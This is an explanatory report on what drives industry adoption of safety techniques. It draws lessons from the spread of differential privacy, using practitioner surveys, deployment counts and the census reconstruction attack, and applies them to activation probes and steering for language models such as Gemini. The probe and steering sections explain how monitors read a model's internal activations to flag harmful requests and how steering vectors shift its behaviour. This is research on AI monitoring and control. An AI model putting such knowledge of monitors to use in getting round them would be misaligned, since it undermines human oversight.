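# What decides whether industry adopts a safety technique: lessons from privacy technology for methods that read or change a model's activations

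## What are differential privacy and activation-level safeguards, and what counts as adoption?

A safety technique is adopted when it moves from published research into regular use in a product, a service or a release process. Some techniques are adopted within a few years of the first paper, and others never are. Both outcomes are unusually well documented in privacy technology. Over several decades, researchers have developed privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), technical methods that limit what anyone can learn about individuals while their data are in use. Companies and statistical agencies have adopted some of these methods but not others.

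Activation-level safeguards are a newer family of methods for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini. They read or change the numbers that a model computes while it processes a request. Google already runs one kind in public versions of Gemini, while other kinds are still mostly confined to research papers. Four causes have been suggested for the adoption of privacy technology: regulation, reputation, engineering cost and measurability. Each may or may not apply to the newer methods.

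### Differential privacy

An attacker can often reconstruct individual records from harmless-looking statistics, as Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues point out in *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2024), a review that grew out of a workshop of industry, academic and public-sector experts. Many people still believe that deleting the names makes a dataset anonymous, and the review adds that some privacy laws, including the US medical privacy law HIPAA, incorporate this mistaken belief.

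Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in the data of one person. A randomised procedure M satisfies DP with strength ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

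Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Since D and D′ can swap places, the limit holds in both directions. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0 the output has the same probabilities whatever the data contain, so it is perfectly private but useless. The procedure needs randomness. One that always reports the exact count fails the test for every ε, because changing one person's answer can take the probability of a given count from 1 to 0. DP is a property of the procedure, not its output, so nobody can tell from a published table whether DP protected the people in it.

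Randomised response, a survey technique that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, illustrates the inequality. In a common version, a surveyor asks 10,000 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated therefore answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3 to 1. The ratio for "no" is also 3 to 1, in the other direction. So exp(ε) = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

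This limits what a snooper can learn about a respondent. Suppose a snooper thought beforehand that a certain respondent had one chance in ten of being a cheat, which is odds of 1 to 9. Hearing "yes" can raise those odds to at most 3 to 9, or one chance in four. The odds can at most triple, and *A glossary of differential privacy terms* describes this factor, exp(ε), as a measure of how much probabilistic information an attacker can gain. The surveyor can still estimate the number of cheats. If 3,000 people answer "yes", the surveyor knows that about 2,500 would have done so even if nobody had cheated. Each real cheat adds half a "yes" on average, so the surplus of 500 points to about 1,000 cheats.

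The protection wears out with use. If the surveyor puts the same question again and the respondent flips fresh coins, the two answers together can shift the odds by 9 to 1, and ε doubles. Anyone who runs DP over a long period has to ration the questions or accept a weaker guarantee. (Which values of ε protect people in practice is a harder matter than the formula suggests.)

In randomised response, people add noise to their answers before giving them. When a phone or a browser does this for its owner, engineers call it local DP. In central DP, people give their true answers to a data holder, who adds noise to the totals before publishing them. Central DP is much more accurate. At ε = ln 3, the surveyor's estimate of 1,000 cheats will typically be off by about 87 people, while a central holder who counts the true answers can meet the same ε with noise of about 1.3 people. But everyone has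 to trust that holder, and Cummings and colleagues list dishonest insiders and governments that demand existing data among the threats adopters should consider. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) adds a distributed model to the local and central ones. Distributed protocols generally need much less noise than local ones, and no single party sees everyone's data.

Developers can also train machine learning models under DP. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each training example at every step and then adds noise. Some tasks cannot be done under DP, and Cummings and colleagues give outlier detection as an example. DP is designed to hide the individual differences that outlier detection looks for.

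### The other privacy technologies

Lohmöller, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Between Promise and Practice*, a review of 34 studies of PETs in business, reserve the term for methods that protect data while someone computes with them. That leaves out encrypted email and virtual private networks, which protect data in storage or on the move. Besides DP, four methods matter for what follows:

- Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay on many separate devices or servers, which send back only updates to the model.
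- Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result from their combined data while none of them sees the others' inputs.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can read.
- Trusted hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a processor that runs a program on data which the machine's own operator cannot inspect.

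These methods restrict who sees the inputs, but none of them alone limits what the result reveals. Ten hospitals could use secure multiparty computation to compute an average without revealing their records to each other, but the average could still expose a patient if someone compared it with last month's. DP limits that leak, so engineers often combine it with one of the other methods.

### Reading activations and changing them

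A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long. These numbers are called activations, and they contain the model's working representation of the text. Researchers have found that simple arithmetic on activations can often recover information about the text, such as whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack.

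A probe is a small classifier that does this arithmetic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how a team at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from one layer near the middle of the model. The simplest type, the linear probe, has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and averages the sums over all the tokens. Then it adds a constant and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

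score = σ(b + average over tokens of w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the list of activations for a token, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Suppose there are only three activations, whose averages are 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and b = −1. The weighted sum is 1.8, adding b gives 0.8, and the score is about 0.69. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.9, the request goes through. The developer finds the weights by training on requests labeled harmful or harmless until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, and chooses the threshold separately. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged, but lets more harmful requests through.

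Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes to answer. The only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the running cost.

Steering changes these same numbers. The developer picks a vector v, a list of numbers as long as the list of activations, and adds some multiple of it while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αv. Every later layer then computes from the altered numbers, which changes the model's answer. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over texts that show a trait, such as refusal or flattery, and subtract the average over texts that lack it. The constant α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

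Probes and steering both depend on researchers finding meaningful directions in a model's activations, and sometimes one direction serves for both, but they work differently as safeguards. A probe does not affect the answer until someone connects its score to an action, such as blocking the request or sending it to a more careful classifier. The developer can count its misses and false alarms on labelled examples. Steering changes the model's answers directly. A vector that makes the model more cautious about weapons may also make it worse at chemistry homework, and to find out, the developer has to compare whole answers, steered and unsteered, across the range of things users ask for. A system can use a probe to decide when to steer, but it then needs the same testing as any other use of steering.

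### Stages of adoption

"Adoption" can mean several things. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) write in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that DP has seen substantial adoption over the past decade. Cummings and colleagues write that DP has yet to become a standard for sharing data, even in institutions where privacy matters most. NIST, the US standards agency, calls DP relatively mature but says that a lack of standards hinders its use. These statements are compatible because they concern different stages of adoption, which run roughly as follows.

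| Stage | What exists | Adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A published method with results on test data | No |
| Prototype | Working code, a pilot or a demonstration | No |
| Shadow deployment | The system runs on real traffic; the developer records its decisions and does not act on them | No |
| Production | Regular use in a product, service or release process | Yes |
| Default | The technique applies unless someone turns it off | Yes |
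| Legal requirement | A binding rule demands the technique | Yes, where organisations comply |

Shadow deployment belongs on the "no" side, because nothing yet depends on the system's decisions and the company can drop it without any user noticing. This row is debatable, since shadow deployment takes real engineering and a company that has got that far is plainly serious. The phrase "release process" means that a developer also counts as a "yes" if it routinely examines a model's activations before deciding whether to release it, even though no customer ever uses the tool.

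Techniques don't have to go through these stages in order, and they can fall back to earlier ones. A law could in principle require a technique before anyone has a working product. Official guidance is weaker than a legal requirement. For example, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's advice on how to judge a vendor's claims about DP, but it doesn't require anyone to use DP.

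A "yes" in the table can also cover quite different uses. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the communication scholar Everett Rogers (1983) recalled interviewing an Iowa farmer in 1954 about a weed spray. The farmer explained at length his peculiar ways of using it, and Rogers recorded him simply as an adopter. Researchers didn't start studying the changes users make to an innovation as they adopt it, which they came to call re-invention, until the 1970s. DP has the same problem, because two companies can both run it in production and give their users very different amounts of protection.

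### Four claims that evidence could refute

The four suggested causes have some support in what organisations report. In the review by Lohmöller and colleagues, 47% of the 34 papers mention compliance with regulation as a motive for using PETs, and 35% mention trust and reputation. Eleven papers mention the costs of adoption as an obstacle, and five mention the difficulty of measuring whether an implementation has succeeded. Because these figures only count the papers that mention a factor, they don't measure how much it influenced decisions. A consideration could come up in every interview without having changed anyone's decision. Finding out how much a factor mattered requires claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

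One possible explanation is regulation, meaning that organisations adopt a technique because a law requires it or makes the alternatives riskier. If so, uptake should rise after a law takes effect, and rise more among the organisations it covers. This explanation is weaker if the leading adopters used the technique before any such law existed, or if covered organisations mostly comply by other means.

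The reputational claim is that organisations adopt a technique to win trust or to recover it after a scandal. If so, adopters should be companies that depend on public opinion, and they should advertise their adoption. Unpublicised deployments where customers never see them would count against the claim.

If engineering demands decide adoption, more companies should adopt a technique as it requires less staff time and computing and loses less accuracy. Better tools should therefore bring new adopters even when nothing else changes. If companies still don't use a technique once these demands are low, or many adopt one while they are high, then engineering demands were not the deciding factor, at least in that case.

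Measurability is the least familiar of the four. The claim is that organisations adopt a technique when they can measure how well it works and what it costs, and can defend those numbers to a manager or an outsider. If two techniques cost about the same, the one with an accepted measure should spread faster. A technique that spread widely while experts still disagreed about how to tell whether it worked would be strong evidence against the claim.

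The claims can overlap. A law may make a technique worth its cost, or a good measure may let a regulator ask for it. But one claim holds without another in enough real cases to make them worth testing separately.

### An older account of why innovations spread

Rogers, writing about innovations in general, held that five attributes, as potential adopters perceive them, strongly influence how fast an innovation spreads. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is its fit with adopters' values, past experience and needs. Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use, and it slows adoption, while the other four attributes speed it up. Trialability is whether people can test it on a small scale first, as every farmer did in a classic study of hybrid corn in Iowa. Observability is how easily others can see the results. In the studies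 Rogers collected, the five attributes together explained between 49% and 87% of the variation in the rate of adoption.

That range is impressive, but we should not rely on it too much here. Rogers conceded that the evidence was far from conclusive on complexity and not strong on trialability, and most of the people studied for relative advantage were American commercial farmers. A farmer can decide alone to plant a new seed, whereas a company that wants to add noise to its statistics needs its lawyers, analysts and engineers to agree. Rogers expected adoption to slow down as more people have a say. He cited the fluoridation of drinking water in American towns, which went faster where a mayor or city manager decided than where the public voted.

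Engineering cost fits easily into Rogers's scheme. It counts partly as lower relative advantage, partly as complexity and, where old systems need rebuilding, partly as poor compatibility. Reputation fits too, since Rogers counted social prestige as part of relative advantage. His example was an expensive navy-blue silo, visible to neighbours from the road, that farmers bought against the advice of agricultural experts.

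Measurability differs from observability, which concerns what outsiders can see. A company might have excellent internal figures on a safeguard that no outsider ever sees. Measurability is closer to trialability in one respect, because an adopter learns little from a trial unless there is something to measure. Probes are easier to trial than steering, because a developer can run a probe silently on live traffic and record its scores, whereas a silent trial of steering means generating a second answer to each request.

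None of Rogers's attributes is specifically about regulation, but it can count under relative advantage, as a penalty for not adopting. Rogers discussed negative incentives, such as Singapore's decision to make families pay hospital costs for a third child. He concluded that incentives in general increase the number of adopters, but that people who adopt for the incentive have less reason to continue. Regulation fits more naturally into later frameworks. Lohmöller and colleagues sort their findings into technological, organisational and environmental factors, and count regulation as environmental. *Explaining high and low performers in complex intervention trials* uses a model from health services research, by Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues, in which the innovation's attributes are part of one of six components, alongside the organisation's inner workings and its outside environment.

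Rogers found that preventive innovations, which people adopt to avoid some unwanted future event, spread especially slowly. Privacy technology and AI safeguards are both of this kind. The benefit is that the event doesn't happen, and nobody can say when it would have. His examples include insurance, soil conservation and seat belts, which only about 20–25% of Americans wore when he wrote. A data breach that never happened is just as hard to show to a budget committee. If Rogers is right, techniques of this sort normally spread slowly, and any that spread quickly need a special explanation.

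### Why adoption stories mislead

Most of the documented cases are successes, usually described by the adopters themselves. Rogers considered the focus on successes one of the most serious failings of his own field. He wrote that researchers knew far more about adoption than about rejection, and more about continued use than about abandonment, because innovations that spread leave evidence to study and rejected ones mostly do not.

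Looking only at companies that publish accounts of adopting a technique can make a law seem decisive when it had no effect. In an invented example, 220 companies consider a technique, and 198 of them operate under a strict privacy law. Of those 198, 18 adopt the technique, as do 2 of the other 22. The adoption rate is one in eleven in both groups, so the law makes no difference. But if the 20 adopters publish accounts and the 200 companies that turned the technique down tell no one, readers see only that 18 of the 20 adopters operated under the law.

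The registry that Nanayakkara and colleagues built lists 21 deployments of DP, so it leaves out organizations that considered DP and didn't deploy it. It may also be missing some adopters, since the 16 practitioners in the accompanying study worried about the effort and risk of making their choices public. The interview studies are small. Of the 34 papers in the review by Lohmöller and colleagues, 23 rest on the researchers' own interviews, with 12 participants on average. There is even less evidence on activation-level safeguards, and developers write much of it. Kramár and colleagues openly report what went wrong, including probes that were trained on short inputs and failed on long ones, but they are describing their own employer's product. A developer that tried probes and gave up would have had less reason to write a paper.

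Rogers thought that adopters were reluctant to admit they had acted for status, so researchers who asked them directly would underestimate that motive. This could bias the interview evidence against reputation as a cause and in favour of regulation, which people are more comfortable citing. The bias may be weaker for companies than for farmers, since companies can comfortably cite their customers' trust as a motive, but it is hard to be sure.

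Rogers suggested several remedies, including collecting data while an innovation is still spreading, comparing a success with a failure in the same setting, and treating rejection as a decision that may have been sensible. Some cases are therefore much more informative than others about the four claims: two companies under the same law that chose differently, a technique that became cheaper while the rules stayed the same, or an organisation that adopted something and later dropped it.

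## How widely is differential privacy used, and what do companies say holds it back?

Two decades after the first paper on differential privacy, its publicly documented deployments number in the dozens, and a handful of organisations run most of them. In *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, Khavkin and Toch (2025) systematically searched the literature and found 42 papers and reports on deployed systems, 32 of them commercial and 10 from governments or non-profits. Their headline figure of 140 also counts academic and background papers. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public registry had over 30 entries in December 2025. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines maintains *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* on his blog, Ted is writing things. The list's main section covers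 nine organisations.

Five of those nine organisations account for 25 of the 31 projects in the main section, if we count Apple's six entries separately. Google has nine, Apple six, the US Census Bureau four, and LinkedIn and Microsoft three each. Facebook, the Wikimedia Foundation, Israel's Ministry of Health and the energy company OhmConnect share the other six. Desfontaines has a further section for projects that haven't fully published their privacy settings, but it adds only four new organisations: the browser maker Brave, the location-data company Spectus and two US government bodies.

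Most of these projects either collect usage data from people's devices, such as which emojis iPhone owners type or how long Windows users spend in each app, or publish statistics. The Wikimedia Foundation has released more than 135 million figures on visits to Wikipedia pages, and Microsoft worked with the International Organization for Migration on a dataset about victims of human trafficking. Four of the 31 projects are datasets about the COVID-19 pandemic. A few train machine learning models, such as the ones that predict the next word on Google's phone keyboard. LinkedIn lets marketers query data about its members and limits how many queries they can run each month.

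The US Census Bureau is well ahead of other statistical agencies in using differential privacy. Khavkin and Toch describe a British pilot on mortality data, Japanese experiments with ε from 0.1 to 100, and an Australian system that protects a single type of query. Most of these are still listed as "no" in the adoption table. Khavkin and Toch also found that healthcare has moved more slowly than other fields, which they attribute to the sensitivity of medical data and the difficulty of complying with laws such as HIPAA.

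### What the counts miss

The true number of deployments is higher than these counts, but nobody knows by how much. A bank that used DP only for internal reports, for example, would probably appear in none of them. Desfontaines leaves out organisations that claim to use DP without pointing to a specific project, and Khavkin and Toch dropped cases with too little documentation. The registry relies on companies and agencies to report their own deployments, according to *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, a news article from Harvard's engineering school.

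Some listed projects, however, are not in regular use. Israel's Ministry of Health released one dataset, on births in 2014. The US Census Bureau's tables on county businesses were a demonstration. Khavkin and Toch include a Chrome system that Google retired in 2021. OpenDP, the Harvard-led project that hosts the registry, acknowledges that some industry applications of DP have only reached the demonstration stage.

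The counts also don't confirm one another, since many of the registry's first cases came from personal blogs, and Khavkin and Toch used two blogs to find recent deployments. We can't infer a growth rate from the counts either. The live registry is larger than the prototype that Nanayakkara and colleagues tested, but the difference may only reflect a more thorough search.

OpenDP reports that use of differential privacy (DP) has grown substantially over the last five years, and nothing in the lists contradicts this. However, *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) concludes that DP has not in practice fulfilled its inventors' promise that it could open confidential data to accurate analysis without secure rooms or usage agreements.

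### Whom the researchers asked

Three studies asked practitioners what hinders the adoption of DP. For *Lessons Learned*, Munilla Garrido, Liu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 people at nine companies that had not deployed DP. Nineteen were analysts or data engineers, and five were data stewards, who decide which colleagues may use which datasets. Some of the companies were small, although the researchers call them "major", and 15 of the 24 interviewees worked at the same firm. Only two interviewees were at all familiar with DP, so the researchers explained it before asking their questions.

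In *Illuminating the Landscape of Differential Privacy*, Panavas, Sarker and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who had worked on real deployments. Nine worked in industry, seven in government and two at non-profits. The researchers found them through personal contacts, referrals and online differential privacy forums. They told the interviewees that they were mainly interested in charts and other visual aids, which probably made communication problems come up more often.

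In *Adopt a PET!*, Shafieinejad, He and Kacsmar (2026) asked 22 people in Canadian industry six open questions about PETs in general. The survey took about 15 minutes. Sixteen respondents came mostly from a non-profit institute's mailing list of 170 contacts, and the researchers recruited the other six through their own networks. The answers were anonymous, so we can't tell how many companies they represent.

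### How a company comes to consider a privacy technology

Shafieinejad and colleagues inferred a five-step decision process from the Canadian answers. First, someone notices a need because a specialist finds a weakness, a law changes, or a client asks for better protection. Staff then look for solutions, and they tend to get ideas from competitors, existing suppliers, industry practice and legal advisers. Next, they weigh the candidates on cost, benefit and fit with the company's systems. If IT, security and compliance staff agree on one, the company tests it and asks its executives for final approval. The company then plans the implementation and continues monitoring, which may reveal a new need and restart the process.

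The researchers combined everyone's descriptions into one diagram, so no single company necessarily works like this. Smaller firms skip much of the process. One respondent wrote that the management team decides directly, with "no real formal process". But the diagram shows that a technique can drop out of consideration early. If nobody whom staff consult suggests DP, the company never weighs its drawbacks.

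This may well be what happens. The survey asked for an example of a privacy technology widely adopted in the respondent's industry. People named encryption, password managers, anonymisation and the document-signing service DocuSign, along with things researchers wouldn't call PETs, such as antivirus software. Nobody named DP. That is weak evidence by itself, because DP isn't widely adopted, so even someone who knew all about it could have answered "encryption".

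Shafieinejad and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that can make a technique the norm. If the technique becomes cheaper to integrate and a supplier builds it into a service that many firms already buy, other firms come to see it as good practice, particularly if a major company promotes it. Their clients hear about it and start to expect the same protection elsewhere, and the remaining firms then adopt it to avoid looking careless. One respondent described part of this loop, writing that demand from clients "reinforces the need for us to adopt it". The loop can also work against an unfamiliar technique. Another respondent wrote about having to educate customers about technologies that big corporations had not fully adopted.

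The researchers inferred the complete loop from scattered answers, and DP doesn't fit it well. By the time the survey closed in January 2025, Google and Apple had both been using DP for at least seven years, yet it had not become a norm among these respondents. Perhaps the loop works only if customers can notice the technique, and iPhone owners can't easily tell that Apple adds noise to emoji counts. Something similar does seem to happen among organisations that already follow DP. OpenDP credits the US census with giving other early adopters confidence, as a form of "social proof".

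Several Canadian respondents left privacy and compliance largely to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. If firms like theirs ever use DP, it will probably be as a setting in a product they already pay for.

### Analysts want exact figures and raw data

At the nine companies without DP, analysts usually begin by looking at the data. They gave Munilla Garrido and colleagues six reasons for needing full access: to get an overall feel for a dataset, to clean it, to reshape it, to debug models, to inspect particular values, and because looking at the data is less work with their usual tools. "I need to see the entire dataset to understand the data," one said. With the DP system the researchers had in mind, analysts would send queries and get noisy answers without ever seeing a record.

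The analysts were willing to accept some noise in general reports, where they thought accuracy of around 98% would be enough and none would accept less than 95%. For financial figures and tracing product faults, they wanted exact or nearly exact numbers. One analyst, who was scared of introducing noise, said that in that job "you are not allowed to be wrong".

Whether DP can reach 98% accuracy depends mostly on how many people each figure counts. The central data holder in the earlier survey example had to add noise of about 1.3 people. That is an error of roughly 0.01% on a count of 10,000, 2% on a count of 65, which is the analysts' limit, and 6.5% on a count of 20. An analyst who splits customers by town, age group and product will soon have many counts around 20.

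Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025) base much of their case in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* on the claim that anonymisation, including DP, works only when the insight a company wants is much broader than the unit it protects, as with statewide statistics about individual consumers. A firm with ten customers has to add far more noise, relative to its data, than a firm with ten million. The article presents no data of its own, but the arithmetic is right. It would explain at least part of the concentration in the lists, because Google, Apple and the Census Bureau all have data on enormous numbers of people. But DP can also be used on smaller datasets, as in the OhmConnect project, which published energy statistics from just 4,948 electricity meters.

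Most of the analysts interviewed liked the idea of using DP to run noisy queries without the usual permissions, because they could start exploring data sooner. Analysts at companies that already gave quick access saw less value in this. At the large companies, analysts asked for a new dataset once or twice a month and typically waited one to two weeks for it. If the data was in another country, the first request could take nine months. The company where most of the interviews took place handled 5,073 requests in 2021 and rejected about 5.6% of them.

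Munilla Garrido and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is mainly an engineering problem and "within striking distance". Their own evidence suggests this is too optimistic. Better software won't help an analyst whose bonus depends on never being wrong, and the researchers suggest that companies change how they reward analysts. The enthusiasm was also hypothetical, since none of these companies had used DP in production.

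### The work needs experts

People who have deployed DP tend to describe problems between the people involved. Panavas and colleagues divide a deployment into five stages: introducing DP to everyone concerned, understanding the data, adding the noise, verifying the result and releasing it. A team that runs into trouble at one stage can end up back at an earlier one. Data custodians, DP experts, subject specialists and managers all take part, and they often don't understand one another. One interviewee complained that policy people have to make the decisions even though they are "the least equipped" to do so.

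Understanding the data is hard. To add noise without distorting anything important, a team has to know how people will use the figures, and one interviewee in government thought it impossible to list every use. Teams also disagreed about how to measure error. Some members of the public distrust any figure to which an agency has deliberately added noise.

Free software exists for much of the mathematics, but Panavas and colleagues regard a DP expert as crucial because a faulty implementation can damage an organisation's reputation or get it into legal trouble. The list of deployments fits with this. According to Desfontaines, the specialist company Tumult Labs helped the Wikimedia Foundation, the US tax authority and even the Census Bureau with their projects. One of the nine companies without DP had trouble finding an outside partner who could fit DP into the company's workflow.

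Schneider and colleagues think a shortage of staff only partly explains the dependence on experts, because each use of DP requires its own design choices. Before a retailer that wants to share sales data sets ε, for example, it has to choose which dataset to protect, whether to hide single purchases, whole customers or whole shops, which variables the protection covers, and which of more than 200 versions of DP to apply. Each choice changes what the guarantee means, so a solution for one company may be useless to the next. By contrast, a company can buy a firewall and switch it on. The article calls some of the difficulties "fundamentally intractable", which is hard to reconcile with the view that DP faces an engineering problem that is close to being solved.

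Much of this disagreement is about whether organisations can reuse choices they have already made. Large companies clearly can, to some extent. Google used the same software library for three of its pandemic datasets, and Microsoft has a standing policy of ε = 4 for training models on users' data. There is much less evidence of companies reusing each other's choices, which a small firm without its own experts would need to do.

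### Cheaper ways to protect data

DP also has to compete with methods that companies already use. One of the nine companies looked into DP and thought it seemed helpful, but concluded that deploying it was "more expensive than doing nothing". The company was already protecting its data with traditional anonymisation and a highly secure system that limited downloads, who could log in, and for how long. Munilla Garrido and colleagues think the company overstated the difference in cost, because the hours that analysts and stewards lose to access requests also cost money, even though they appear on nobody's budget. This is a fair point, but a manager comparing two budgets would still see DP as the expensive option.

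Schneider and colleagues list more of these alternatives, including aggregation, encryption, deletion rules, vetting of users and contracts with the people who receive the data. They consider them easier to deploy than DP and often sufficient for compliance. They say that firms that do adopt anonymisation do so largely for branding. Respondents to the Canadian survey mention more ordinary concerns that might apply to any software, such as affordability, ease of use, time and the need to persuade colleagues.

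### Stated reasons and causes

The table lists each study's findings on the four suggested causes, then on factors partly or wholly outside them. A dash means the researchers did not report the factor as a finding.

| Factor | Munilla Garrido and colleagues: companies without DP | Shafieinejad and colleagues: Canadian industry, all PETs | Panavas and colleagues: people who deployed DP |
|---|---|---|---|
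| Regulation | Stewards cite a legal duty to protect data | Seven respondents link it to adoption | Teams have to manage privacy rules at release |
| Reputation | Stewards want privacy to match a premium product | Privacy helps to win clients | A faulty implementation could harm the organisation |
| Engineering cost | Current tools take a lot of work to deploy | Budget, time and staff all matter | Teams repeat stages when checks fail |
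| Measurability | Companies cannot measure the privacy they have now | Firms are unsure what satisfies the rules | Teams disagree about how to measure error |
| Compatibility with existing systems | DP tools integrate poorly | New tools must work with old ones | Existing uses of the data are hard to list |
| Access to raw data | Analysts give six reasons for needing it | — | — |
| Loss of accuracy | Analysts want about 98% | One respondent asks for accuracy | Some users distrust the noise |
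| Staff expertise | Two of 24 had any familiarity with DP | Firms lean on consultants and suppliers | Decision-makers often understand least |
| What competitors do | — | Large firms set the norm | — |

All four suggested causes appear in every column of the table, so we can't use it to work out which matters most. Counting mentions wouldn't help much. Seven of the 22 Canadians connected regulation with adoption, but the questions were open, so the other 15 may not have thought of it. Canada's parliament was also considering a new privacy bill during most of the survey, which could have made people more likely to mention regulation. People who answer a voluntary survey about privacy also probably care about privacy more than their colleagues do.

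Studies like these are good at finding obstacles that an outsider wouldn't guess, such as the analysts' attachment to raw data. They can't show that an obstacle prevents adoption, because none of them compares similar companies that did and didn't adopt DP. Comparing the companies without DP to the people who had deployed it is a poor substitute, but it does count against some simple explanations. The successful teams also struggled with scarce expertise and distrust of noise, so these problems don't always stop a project, though they surely slow it down.

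The need for raw data comes up only among the companies without DP, which makes it a more promising explanation. But the two groups also wanted DP for different things. The nine companies were considering it for internal analysis by staff who could already get the full data if they waited, and adopting it might have stopped an analyst from opening a table directly. Most of the listed deployments give figures to outsiders or collect them from people's phones and computers, and the recipients mostly never had the raw data. For example, Wikipedia's researchers gained daily page views by country when the Wikimedia Foundation adopted DP.

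## Did regulation make organisations adopt differential privacy?

The 2020 US census is the clearest case of a legal duty leading an organisation to adopt differential privacy. But the duty was decades old when the Census Bureau chose differential privacy to meet it, and in June 2026 the Bureau's parent department banned the method. General privacy laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), cover far more organisations, but few known deployments resulted from them.

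Part of the reason is that "regulation" can mean several kinds of pressure, and they don't have the same effects.

| Kind of pressure | How it works | Example | DP deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to reach an outcome | The law sets a result and leaves the method open | Title 13, the US census law; most of the GDPR | The 2020 census; few others |
| Duty to use a method | The law names the technique | None known for DP | None |
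| Safe harbour | Anyone who uses a listed method counts as complying | HIPAA's list of identifiers to delete | None; it favours other methods |
| Official guidance | A public body gives advice that binds nobody | NIST's guidelines on DP | None clearly due to it |

### An old duty and a new attack

Title 13 forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that would let a reader identify the data of a particular person or business. Employees who leak such data face up to five years in prison. The Bureau must also give the states detailed population counts within a year of census day for redrawing voting districts. The smallest areas in those counts are census blocks, which averaged about 50 residents in 2010, though many had only a handful.

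Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau relied mainly on swapping from 1990 to 2010. The Bureau exchanged the records of easily recognised households with those of similar households elsewhere. It kept the swapping rate secret, so most users treated the tables as exact.

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that publishing too many accurate statistics about a dataset reveals nearly all of it. For example, suppose one table shows that a block has three residents, with an average age of 40 and a median age of 30, and another shows that two of them are male, with an average age of 58. All three ages add up to 120 and the males' ages add up to 116, so the third resident is a four-year-old girl. Since the median is 30, one of the males is 30 and the other is 86.

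The Bureau tried this on the whole country. Its researchers treated about six billion of the statistics it had published from the 2010 census as equations and used software to search for a set of residents in each block that fitted them. When they compared the results with the confidential records, the reconstructed record was exactly right on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46% of the population. Allowing an error of one year in age raised the share to 71%.

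Those records had no names. The researchers added names to 138 million of them by matching them with commercial databases of names, addresses, ages and sexes. When they checked the results against the confidential files, 52 million were correct, or 17% of the population. They then used the Bureau's own files to represent better lists of names, and correctly matched 179 million records, or 58% of the population.

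These numbers alarmed the Bureau, but they are harder to interpret than they look. An outsider using the commercial data would have been right about only 38% of the names and would not have known which ones. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper raised a more basic objection, that the experiment had no control group. If everyone on a block is white, a guess of "white" will always be right, even without an attack. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated random guessing and concluded that chance would produce most of the matches the Bureau had reported.

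John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and colleagues answered this in a 2023 paper. They looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, so that guessing the most common one would always be wrong. In blocks that an attacker could prove they had reconstructed perfectly, they inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. This seems a good answer to the point about chance. It does not settle whether discovering a neighbour's race is harmful enough to justify less accurate statistics for everyone, or whether it is even illegal. Ruggles and others have argued that Title 13 protects respondents' identities, not every characteristic that someone might infer about them.

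### What the Bureau built

The Bureau had used DP once before, in a 2008 online map of where Americans live and work, so it had staff and outside advisers who understood the method. It announced in 2017 and 2018 that it would use DP for the 2020 census. Desfontaines writes that the Bureau tried several alternatives, and that of the methods that stopped the attack, DP kept the statistics most useful. Schneider and colleagues point out that a large team of experts took more than five years to apply DP to a census with seven questions.

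The system adds noise to counts for the nation, the states, the counties and so on down to the blocks. A second step adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative and the smaller areas add up to the larger ones. This step introduces its own errors, because noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, but an adjusted count can't fall below zero. Very small groups therefore come out too large on average, and larger ones lose people to compensate. The state totals, which determine how many seats each state gets in Congress, contain no added noise.

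In early public tests the Bureau set ε at 4 for the data on people. After data users complained about the errors, the Bureau raised it to 10.3 in April 2021 and then to 17.14 in the final redistricting data. Another 2.47 for the data on housing brought the total to 19.61. The Bureau used a slightly looser version of DP, which allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit. An ε of 17.14 would let a snooper's odds rise by a factor of about 28 million in the worst case. Desfontaines, who defends the census decision, says that the Bureau chose its settings to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to provide a very strong provable guarantee. The protection therefore depends a good deal on evidence that known attacks fail against the noisy tables. Abowd and colleagues also reported such evidence.

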